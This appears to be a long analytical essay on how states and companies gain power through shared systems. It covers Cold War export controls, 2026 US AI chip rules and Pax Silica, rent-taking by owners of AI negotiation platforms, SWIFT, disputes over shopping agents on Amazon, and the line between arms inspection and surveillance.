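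American customs officers have gone further with imports, increasingly using AI to catch tariff evasion and illicit goods before the cargo arrives, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*. Much of the same software could work on exports, but its use at the border doesn't show that it would catch smugglers who plan around it.

### CoCom

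The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. CoCom had no treaty. Members had to agree unanimously on changes to the lists and on exceptions, and each government enforced the lists at home.

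Some members openly abandoned parts of the embargo. In 1957, Britain stopped applying the stricter controls that CoCom had placed on China during the Korean War. The United States, which led the embargo, also wanted to make sales of its own. In the 1970s it came to ask for more exceptions than any other member, according to Michael Mastanduno's history of the committee, *Economic Containment* (1992).

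In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's export rules by supplying the Soviet Union with milling machines and controls that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The export papers described simpler machines, and software comparing records might have caught the mismatch. CoCom heard about the deal anyway in 1985, when an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to the committee. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and they dropped the matter until the United States pressed them to reopen it. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years, but it treated the parent company more leniently after American firms that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied on its behalf.

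Better monitoring would have made no difference in the worst quarrel of the period, because European governments defied the United States openly. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to deliver anyway. The US government penalised several of the companies, then lifted the sanctions after about five months.

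### Why states follow a leader

Someone has to pay for the policing. Suppose it costs 20 a year and is worth 6 to each of ten equal states. It would be worth 60 to them together, but none will pay 20 alone to get 6. If one large state gains 25, it will pay alone, and the rest will benefit for free. Hegemonic stability theory applies this reasoning to the world economy, holding that it stays open and orderly only when one dominant state bears the cost. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to.

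The political scientist Duncan Snidal replied in 1985 that a few middling states can supply order together, as four of the ten could here by contributing 5 each. He added that a state strong enough to supply order is also strong enough to make others contribute, so weak states may be worse off under a stable order. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can outlast a leader's decline if institutions keep members informed about who is complying.

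Cheap AI monitoring would support Keohane's argument. If it cut the cost of policing from 20 to 5, any of the ten states would gain even by paying the full cost alone, so they would no longer need a leader. But it could also help a declining leader keep its position, because policing would use up less of its strength.

Hegemonic stability theory doesn't explain why a state would join an order that leaves it worse off than before. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) offers an explanation. When a few powerful states can gain by cooperating without the others, their agreement may end the status quo the others preferred. The others then join because staying out would now be worse. The lower village in the river valley did this when it signed for 12 after losing its original 20. Gruber called this go-it-alone power, and it needs no threat. One of his cases was the North American Free Trade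 Agreement. After Canada and the United States signed a trade deal in 1988, Mexico risked losing American customers to Canadian companies, and in 1990 it sought its own deal.

It is hard to prove what Mexico would have chosen if the old situation had still been available. Its reformers also wanted a treaty that later governments couldn't easily undo, which would have appealed to them even without the Canadian deal. Testing Gruber's explanation requires comparing a member's position with what it had before the bloc formed, because almost any bloc will look good for its members when they are compared with today's outsiders.

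John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives leading states a reason to use less of this power than they have. A state that has just won a great war knows its advantage will shrink. If it takes all it can, others will resist as soon as they are able. It can give them less reason to leave later by giving up some gains now and tying itself to institutions in which they have a say. Ikenberry's main example is the American-led order after 1945. Critics such as Randall Schweller doubt that institutions restrain a very strong state. In 1971, for example, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting America's allies.

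If AI lets a leading power detect and punish defection more easily, that power needs less consent from other states, which could weaken Ikenberry's argument for restraint. But the monitoring works best when allies share their customs and company records, and they might stop sharing them if the leading power used the records against them.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Unlike CoCom, the American controls on AI chips don't depend on agreement among members. The United States claims legal authority over many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. These foreign direct product rules combine a test of the product with a test of its destination or user (Holland & Knight, 2024). BIS has expanded its controls since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).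 In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. Allies and companies protested, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to rent computing power that American controls deny them. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for these customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote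 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

Exporters must obtain evidence that foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and a data centre that refuses to provide this evidence risks losing its supply. This shifts much of the work of policing from the US government to companies abroad, and it does not involve AI.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports to about 40 countries already needed them, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that buyers in the five countries are exempt if they have American headquarters and the exporter files monthly reports. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can import without one. The United States also still considers licences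 for some less powerful chips to China case by case. Like its CoCom exceptions, this makes it harder for the United States to ask other countries to give up sales.

Smuggling gives the United States a real reason to act. In March 2026, prosecutors charged an IT company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China through a Southeast Asian intermediary, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). But smuggling doesn't explain why having an American parent company should decide who needs a licence, since American companies can also break export rules. In February, BIS announced that Applied Materials would pay $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment.

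### Pax Silica and the export packages

The United States also offers rewards. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies assemble full packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. American officials will present the chosen packages abroad, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Baker Botts reports that the companies get faster export licences and priority for federal credit. They had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). A buyer may get a good system quickly, but if it can't replace one part without replacing the others, it will be worse off if its next negotiation fails.

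Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, covers the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories. They promised to favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This promise extends beyond supply chains to how each country governs AI at home.

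The December text, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to "coercive dependencies" and to protecting technology from "countries or entities of concern". A version on the Lithuanian government's website, also called the *Pax Silica Declaration*, has "excessive dependencies" instead and omits both the second phrase and the December text's tribute to President Trump's call for American leadership. These changes suggest that partners had some say over the wording, or that Washington expected them to object.

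On 15 November, the day BIS announced the chip rule, ten countries signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration (reprinted in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The signatories agreed that protecting sensitive technology is a shared task and decided to set up working groups. Singapore signed, but the chip rule still put it on the list of five countries. Israel signed too, but its chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the rule. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers without separate approval. The United Arab Emirates got better terms, with exemptions for certain approved companies and a presumption that BIS will grant other licences.

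Gruber's theory therefore fits the chip controls better than it fits Pax Silica. Since 2022, BIS has removed many countries' option of buying advanced chips without asking Washington, and signing the Pax Silica declaration doesn't restore it. Some governments may have signed because they expected to gain. The Philippine president linked his country's support to a planned industrial hub, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

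### China's controls and offers

China can restrict supply too. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets made from them. In October, it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This claim to authority over goods made abroad is much like the American one. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year.

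Countries between the United States and China can suffer from the actions of both. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

China makes offers as well. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and promised to share AI with poorer countries. Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which foreign users can keep running even if relations with China worsen. A country that can turn to either power has a better fallback if negotiations with one of them fail, unless each starts to punish it for dealing with the other.

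### Club or instrument of rule

American officials called Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that was not about isolating others, The Tribune reported. Others have called it a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A club can treat outsiders badly and still treat its members as equals. How it treats outsiders matters less to members than who can change the rules, whether the leader has to follow them, and what a member can do about a decision it thinks is wrong.

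| | CoCom | Pax Silica declarations | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | All members, unanimously | Governments that choose to sign | The United States |
| Who enforces them | Each member at home | Nobody | The United States, worldwide |
| Does the leader follow them? | Yes, with many exceptions | There are few duties to follow | American-owned buyers are exempt in five countries |
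| What an unhappy state can do | Block a change | Refuse to sign | Comment, lobby or retaliate |

Pax Silica binds nobody, so it is closer to a club than an instrument of rule. But Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* warns that Europe could help secure a supply chain that others control, and notes that the operating rules are still to come. European officials had already objected to vague definitions and to possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate.

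The chip controls come much closer to domination. The Commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting other American officials. The November rule took effect four days after its announcement, though the public has until January to comment. Foreign companies that act against American interests may end up on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, "even where no export violation occurs", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes. The law behind the controls exempts them from the usual court review of government decisions. Miller & Chevalier (2026) finds that the United States increasingly uses export controls as a general tool of foreign policy. Allied protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, but allies have no way to make Washington listen. An appeals panel with non-American members would give them one, even if most of the controls stayed in place.

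Better monitoring could make such controls less sweeping. According to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*, senior Republicans want to pass four bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. If BIS could tell which data centre in Singapore was passing chips on, it would have less reason to require licences for the whole country. But BIS could also use that information to cut off a single company over an unrelated dispute, and other governments would be less likely to unite against that than against a rule covering five countries.

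## What does the owner of a shared coordination system gain?

American power over AI chips comes from controlling something that others need to buy. A company can gain similar power by running a system that others use to deal with each other. Suppose ten firms negotiate all their contracts through AI delegates on one system, which makes them 100 a year better off in total than they would be without any such system. The best alternative would give them 70, but moving to it would cost the equivalent of 10 a year in new software, retraining and lost records. Leaving would give them 70 − 10 = 60 a year. They will stay as long as they keep at least 60, so the owner can take up to 40. Economists call the part of this income beyond what the owner needs to keep the system running a rent.

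The firms would pay 30 of the 40 because the system is better than the alternative, and the other 10 to avoid the cost of switching. The owner can therefore raise the maximum by 1 by making the system worth 1 more or by making it cost 1 more to leave. The second may be cheaper, since it might require only a file format that no other system can read. If the alternative improves to 90 and the cost of switching falls to 2, leaving is worth 88 and the owner can take at most 12.

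Stored data can make the system worth more. A delegate that has handled a firm's contracts for three years knows which terms the firm later regretted and which suppliers deliver late. Suppose both systems were worth 70 when new, and the records account for the extra 30. A law that let the firms take their records with them might then be enough to raise the alternative's value to 90 and cut the cost of switching to 2.

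Network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people use it, also raise the 100, but their effect on the alternative can matter more. The alternative is worth 70 only if all ten firms move to it, because a firm that moves alone has nobody there to negotiate with. If each firm expects the others to stay, it must choose between this system and none, and the owner could take nearly all of the 100.

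| | Gain on the system | Best alternative | Cost of switching | Most the owner can take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can leave together | 100 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Better alternative, portable records | 100 | 90 | 2 | 12 |
| Each firm expects the others to stay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

To get from the bottom row to the top one, the firms have to coordinate their exit, and the tool they would normally use for that belongs to the owner.

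Competition can return some of the rent to users before they are locked in. If two owners each expect to earn 40 a year for five years from the same group of firms, either could afford to spend up to 200 on free service and discounts to win it. But only firms that join early get the discounts. Discounts also don't stop the owner from using the system for something other than profit.

### Whose system becomes the common one?

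Before anyone can charge rent, the users have to settle on a system. Suppose two large companies each have their own. If both use the same system, its owner gets 60 and the other company gets 40. If each keeps its own, they can't deal with each other and get 10 each. Each would rather use the other's system than be left alone with its own, so neither will want to leave whichever system they choose. But each would prefer that they choose its own.

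*How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle* (Farrell, 2024) connects this kind of game with the political scientist Jack Knight's argument that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think. Suppose A has so many customers of its own that it gets 35 if the two systems stay separate. A then loses only 5 by refusing B's system, while B loses 30 by refusing A's, so B will probably give in first.

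Stephen Krasner applied this reasoning to states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that in most disputes over global communications, states could already see arrangements that would benefit them all and were fighting over which to adopt. Many scholars at the time instead explained international rules as solutions to a shared problem, in which states miss out on gains because they lack information or can't monitor each other. Efficient arrangements, such as the three villages' reservoir deal, form what economists call the Pareto frontier. There are many points on it, and Krasner found that the relative power of states explained which one they ended up at better than clever design did.

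Every country wanted to keep satellites from jamming each other, for example, but countries that already had satellites preferred to assign orbital positions first-come, first-served, while poorer countries wanted positions reserved for later. States had little conflict when they only needed to avoid interference, as with most of the radio spectrum before the 1970s. When they disagreed on basic principles and some were much stronger, as in cross-border radio broadcasting, no common rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased. New technologies often started the disputes by changing who had power.

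Krasner didn't think institutions were irrelevant, since without them everyone would have been worse off. His theory can become circular if a researcher decides who was powerful by looking at who won. But it exposes a gap in the case for AI coordination tools. They may be very good at finding deals that benefit everyone. Once no such deals are left, any further change benefits one side at the other's expense, and the owner of the system can influence which side gains.

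### SWIFT

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments can exploit a shared system that companies built for ordinary business reasons. New users tend to join where others already are, so networks develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can watch that traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

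Their main example is SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the early 1970s, banks sent these instructions abroad by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The New York bank that later became Citibank developed a faster system and hoped other banks would adopt it. European banks and some of its American rivals feared becoming dependent on it, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative run by its users. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT.

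A cooperative has little reason to overcharge its own members, so the banks had largely solved the problem of rent. But they had also put records of a large share of the world's cross-border payments in one place. An international body that fights money laundering asked for access in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia, which made the subpoena hard to refuse. The Treasury searched the records secretly until the New York Times revealed the programme in 2006. European governments objected at first but later accepted the searches as long as the United States shared what it found.

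In 2012, the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and threatened new sanctions, the EU wanted Iran to keep its access. SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, disconnected important Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

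An attempt to limit SWIFT's market power had made it more useful for this purpose. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission found in 1997 that it had a monopoly and required it to open its network more widely. More institutions then joined and came to depend on it. Open access protects users from arbitrary exclusion by the owner, but it makes exclusion by a government more damaging.

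Farrell and Newman present their case studies of SWIFT and the internet as a first test of the theory. In the internet case, the United States watched much of the traffic but rarely cut anyone off, because it had few legal means of making its technology companies do so and thought an open internet served its interests. Controlling a hub is therefore of limited use to a government without suitable laws. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because they have many sellers and routes.

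*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence to include any actor, not just a government, that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. By that definition, a company that runs a hub could weaponize interdependence by watching its users and cutting them off for its own purposes.

### What the owner of an AI mediator could take

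A payment message records what two firms agreed on, but an AI mediator may also have a record of what each would have accepted. Suppose a seller tells the mediator in confidence that she would accept 40, and a buyer tells it that he would pay 100. An ordinary broker who charged 5% on a price of 70 would earn 3.5. The mediator's owner could instead have it tell the buyer that the best available price is 95 and offer the seller 45. Both would accept, because each is better off by 5 than with no deal, and the owner would keep the difference of 50.

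The owner could use the same knowledge to set its fees. In the opening example, suppose five of the firms would leave if the fee were above 2 and the other five if it were above 6. If we ignore the effect of one firm's departure on the rest, a single fee of 2 brings in 20 from all ten firms, and a single fee of 6 brings in 30 but drives half of them away. If the owner can tell from their negotiations which five have good alternatives, it can charge those firms 2 and the others 6, which brings in 40 and keeps all ten.

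Ranking gives the owner another source of income. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, AI delegates strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a restaurant would pay well to have its offer arrive first. The owner chooses the default terms too. If its standard contract lets buyers pay after 60 days, many small suppliers will wait that long for their money because they never thought to ask for 30 days. The owner of a mediator could also influence what the parties consider fair.

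An owner that provides arbitration has a reason to please whoever brings the most cases. A credit card company may have thousands of disputes, while each customer has one. In 2009, the National Arbitration Forum, an American company that handled many consumer debt cases, stopped taking new ones after Minnesota's attorney general sued it, alleging that it hid its ties to the debt collection industry. Its arbitrators were human. An AI arbitrator might be easier to test for this bias, because an inspector could run the same case repeatedly and change only the names. But the inspector would need access to the system, which the owner might refuse.

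No study has measured how often the owners of AI mediators or arbitrators do any of this, and few such systems are in commercial use. There is more evidence on whether owners will allow someone else's AI delegate onto their system.

### Amazon and other companies' agents

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon claimed Perplexity had accessed accounts covertly and created security risks. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026) reports that Amazon also said Perplexity had agreed to pause such shopping in 2024, then resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads, as quoted in The Indian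 Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

Both explanations could be true. An agent that holds customers' passwords is a security risk, and Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024. An outside agent can also compare Amazon's prices with those of other shops and buy from any of them. This gives customers better alternatives and makes switching almost effortless, which reduces how much Amazon can take.

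A federal judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon in March 2026, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a law against computer hacking. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the ban. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the agent works. The agent sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the customer's browser. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing the site. The court also said that a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

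The court limited its decision to the facts before it, and an agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers might not have the same protection. In September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

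On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, without needing the hacking law. It told shoppers that using an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't warned it and that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' passwords, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Meta had announced that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity. Amazon also used a file of instructions for automated visitors on its website to bar 99 named agents, including Google's shopping agent. But software can ignore the file, and Amazon couldn't list Muse there because Meta had published no name for it.

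All three of Amazon's complaints were about Meta, but Search Engine Journal points out that the conditions are an agreement with the shopper. So a customer who sends an outside agent may be the one who breaks the agreement. Amazon also sends an agent of its own to other companies' websites to buy products, through its Buy for Me feature, and in early 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking.

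### Rules for payments

Agents that buy things also need a way to prove to a shop or bank that their principal approved the purchase. In September 2025, Google announced a set of rules called the Agent Payments Protocol, under which a customer digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy. The same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes.

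Shops, banks and customers would all benefit from a common set of rules, but each company would benefit most if everyone adopted its own, much like the states in Krasner's disputes. Google, OpenAI and Stripe published their rules for anyone to use, which makes it harder to charge for them. But an open set of rules can still lead to a service that one company controls. When OpenAI introduced purchases in ChatGPT, shops had to apply to take part and pay a fee on each sale. OpenAI said it would not favour participating products in its search results, but when several shops sold the same product, one factor in their ranking would be whether they offered checkout inside ChatGPT. OpenAI said this made buying easier, which is plausible, but the ranking also gave shops a reason to sign up and pay the fee.

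### Losing access

In June 2025, Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf made an AI coding tool, and reports said that OpenAI was about to buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also said it had limited computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. In September 2025, citing legal and security risks, it barred companies more than half owned by entities from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate.

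Other cases began with government sanctions. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that EU sanctions had no legal force in India, and Microsoft restored the service within about a week. In another case, whose facts are disputed, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source package developed for the German government.

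None of these cases involved a system for negotiating or settling disputes. A company that loses its email mid-negotiation can still use the telephone, but one that has let an AI delegate handle its contracts for years might have nobody left who knows what it agreed to and why. The system's owner could then get its way on an unrelated matter because the company fears being cut off. That would be domination in the republican sense, even if the owner charged nothing and never cut anyone off. A guaranteed notice period and a right of appeal would reduce that power even if the fee stayed the same.

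### What limits the owner

Users can protect themselves by keeping a second system in use. If this removes the cost of switching in the opening example, the most the owner can take falls from 40 to 30, so the second system is worth having if it costs the firms less than 10 a year. But a second system from another American company would not protect a firm from American sanctions.

Interoperability, which lets users of different systems deal with each other, does more. If a delegate on one system can negotiate with a delegate on any other, a firm can switch systems on its own without losing its partners. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required WhatsApp to let competing messaging services connect to it. The first two to do so, BirdyChat and Haiket, were little known, so a legal right to connect doesn't quickly produce strong rivals. Interoperability also needs common rules, and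 the company that writes them may gain some of the power that the system's owner loses.

A company can also run an open-weight model as its delegate on its own computers, though such models tend to lag behind the best closed ones. No outside owner could then read the delegate's instructions or switch it off. But the company would still need a mediator, a payment network or a marketplace that the other side also used, and self-hosting gives it no control over those.

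Owners also have to consider that users may leave if they feel exploited. If an owner can take 40 a year for two years before users build an alternative, or 20 a year indefinitely, the lower rate earns it more in total after four years. An owner that expects to lose its position soon has less reason to hold back, and so does a government that uses the system in an emergency. Farrell and Newman expect states to leave a network once the harm of staying outweighs the benefit, and they think American allies are the most likely to be able to build another. Allies have found this hard so far. In 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel for trade with Iran that avoided the American financial system. It completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

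Users can only leave over abuse they know about. A bank notices at once when SWIFT disconnects it, but banks and their customers didn't know for almost five years that the US Treasury was searching SWIFT's records. Likewise, the buyer who paid 95 and the seller who received 45 would each think they had got an acceptable deal. A rule that made the mediator show both sides the whole transaction would reveal the 50 that the mediator kept. American truckers have a similar right to see what a customer paid the broker who hired them, though many brokers' contracts require them to waive it.

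## When does verification become surveillance?

Banks sent SWIFT their payment records so that money would reach the right account. The US Treasury searched the same records for terrorists, and nobody could have told the two uses apart by looking at the data.

Suppose two fishing companies share a bay and agree that each will land at most 100 tonnes a season. Each puts a camera above the sorting tables on its boats, and an AI system they have jointly hired counts the fish. This is verification because the companies have agreed on what the system may look at (the sorting tables), who may see the results (the two companies), what it is for (checking the catch limit) and who can stop it (either company, by ending the pact with a month's notice).

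The same cameras can become tools of surveillance. Their microphones may record the crew discussing a strike, though counting fish requires no audio. One company may study the other's footage to find its best fishing grounds. Or the cameras may keep running after the pact expires because an insurer finds the recordings useful.

People often have a good reason for using data in a new way, which makes the change hard to oppose. In 2020, Singapore's government promised to use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace covid infections. In January 2021, it admitted that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes.

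### UNSCOM in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the country. Iraq accepted these terms as a condition of the ceasefire, so its consent was limited.

The inspectors themselves started the eavesdropping, because Iraqi security units were hiding evidence from them. Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners that could pick up the units' radio and phone traffic. According to Time, inspectors at first carried the scanners in backpacks. But the same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening for hidden weapons could also learn how his guards worked.

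Ritter later said the United States had taken over the listening system, received all the data and passed none of it back to UNSCOM. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, denied letting this happen, according to a Boston Globe report archived by the Global Policy Forum.

In March 1999, the Washington Post reported on a separate operation that American intelligence had hidden from UNSCOM itself (Gellman, 1999). For three years, American intelligence had placed agents and equipment in the UN teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Technicians who built relay stations for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras had hidden antennas inside them. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that the information had nothing to do with banned weapons. Butler, his predecessor and the UN secretary-general all denied knowing about the operation. Gellman relied on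 US government employees and classified documents, so outsiders can't check the whole account. But The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* reports that an unnamed American official had already admitted that the United States collected some military information while taking part in inspections.

UNSCOM's inspectors had a mandate to look for weapons in Iraq, and listening to the units that hid the weapons arguably fell within it. But the hidden antennas served a purpose that neither Iraq nor the UN had accepted, and UNSCOM couldn't stop the operation because it didn't know about it.

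Inspections had already ended by then. Scoblic (1999) recounts in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* that UNSCOM suspended its work when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and never resumed it. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and the Security Council was divided, so the spying was not the only cause. But Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, often as an excuse, and now it had evidence. UNSCOM had borrowed many of its staff from governments, but its successor hired its inspectors as UN employees.

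### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since 1974, lets inspectors check its nuclear material only to verify that none of it goes into weapons. On 10 June 2025, an Iranian intelligence source claimed that secret Israeli documents showed the agency passing Iran's confidential letters to Israel, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The source also said the agency had revealed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. On 12 June, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief, calling him 'partner'* reports that Iran's foreign ministry accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of making the agency a partner in the war.

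Iran has published little to support the claim. *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, from the Israeli outlet Ynet, reports that the first documents were mainly personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency and did not appear to deal directly with Grossi. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that Grossi called the accusations lies and said the bombed sites were already well known. His second point explains how Israel could have found the sites without the agency's help, but it doesn't address the letters or the scientists' names. Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'* reports that the agency said in May 2025 it had conclusive evidence of Iran collecting and analysing its confidential documents, which Iran denies.

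A smaller but better documented incident followed an inspection of the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025. Inspectors took some pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna when they should have left them at the site. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), but maintained that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran called the removal a breach and barred the two inspectors involved. The agency considered the ban unjustified. The United States bombed Fordow on 22 June, but nothing in the public record connects the pages to the attack.

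Inspections pose a problem for Iran even if nothing leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports to a board of 35 countries, including the United States. The board needs to know how much enriched uranium Iran has and how far Iran has enriched it. A government deciding whether to bomb Iran needs the same information. The safeguards agreement restricts what inspectors may do with this information, but it can't stop a government on the board from considering what the agency reports when making that decision.

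Iran and the IAEA also disagree about who can stop the inspections. In July 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which insisted that the safeguards agreement can't be suspended under any circumstances. The agency offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns, and in September they agreed on a way to resume inspections. Iran declared that deal terminated in November after the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

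A second war began in February 2026. That November, Murphy reported that inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025 (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Iran had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Its state broadcaster, Press TV, reported that Iran rejects unlimited inspections while it faces military threats (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). A country under threat of attack has reason to hide what an enemy might bomb. But if it could halt inspections whenever it felt threatened, it could also use a threat as cover for building a weapon.

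### Location checks on AI chips

The United States wants to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia stays there. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres each way, would take at least 25 milliseconds. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer.

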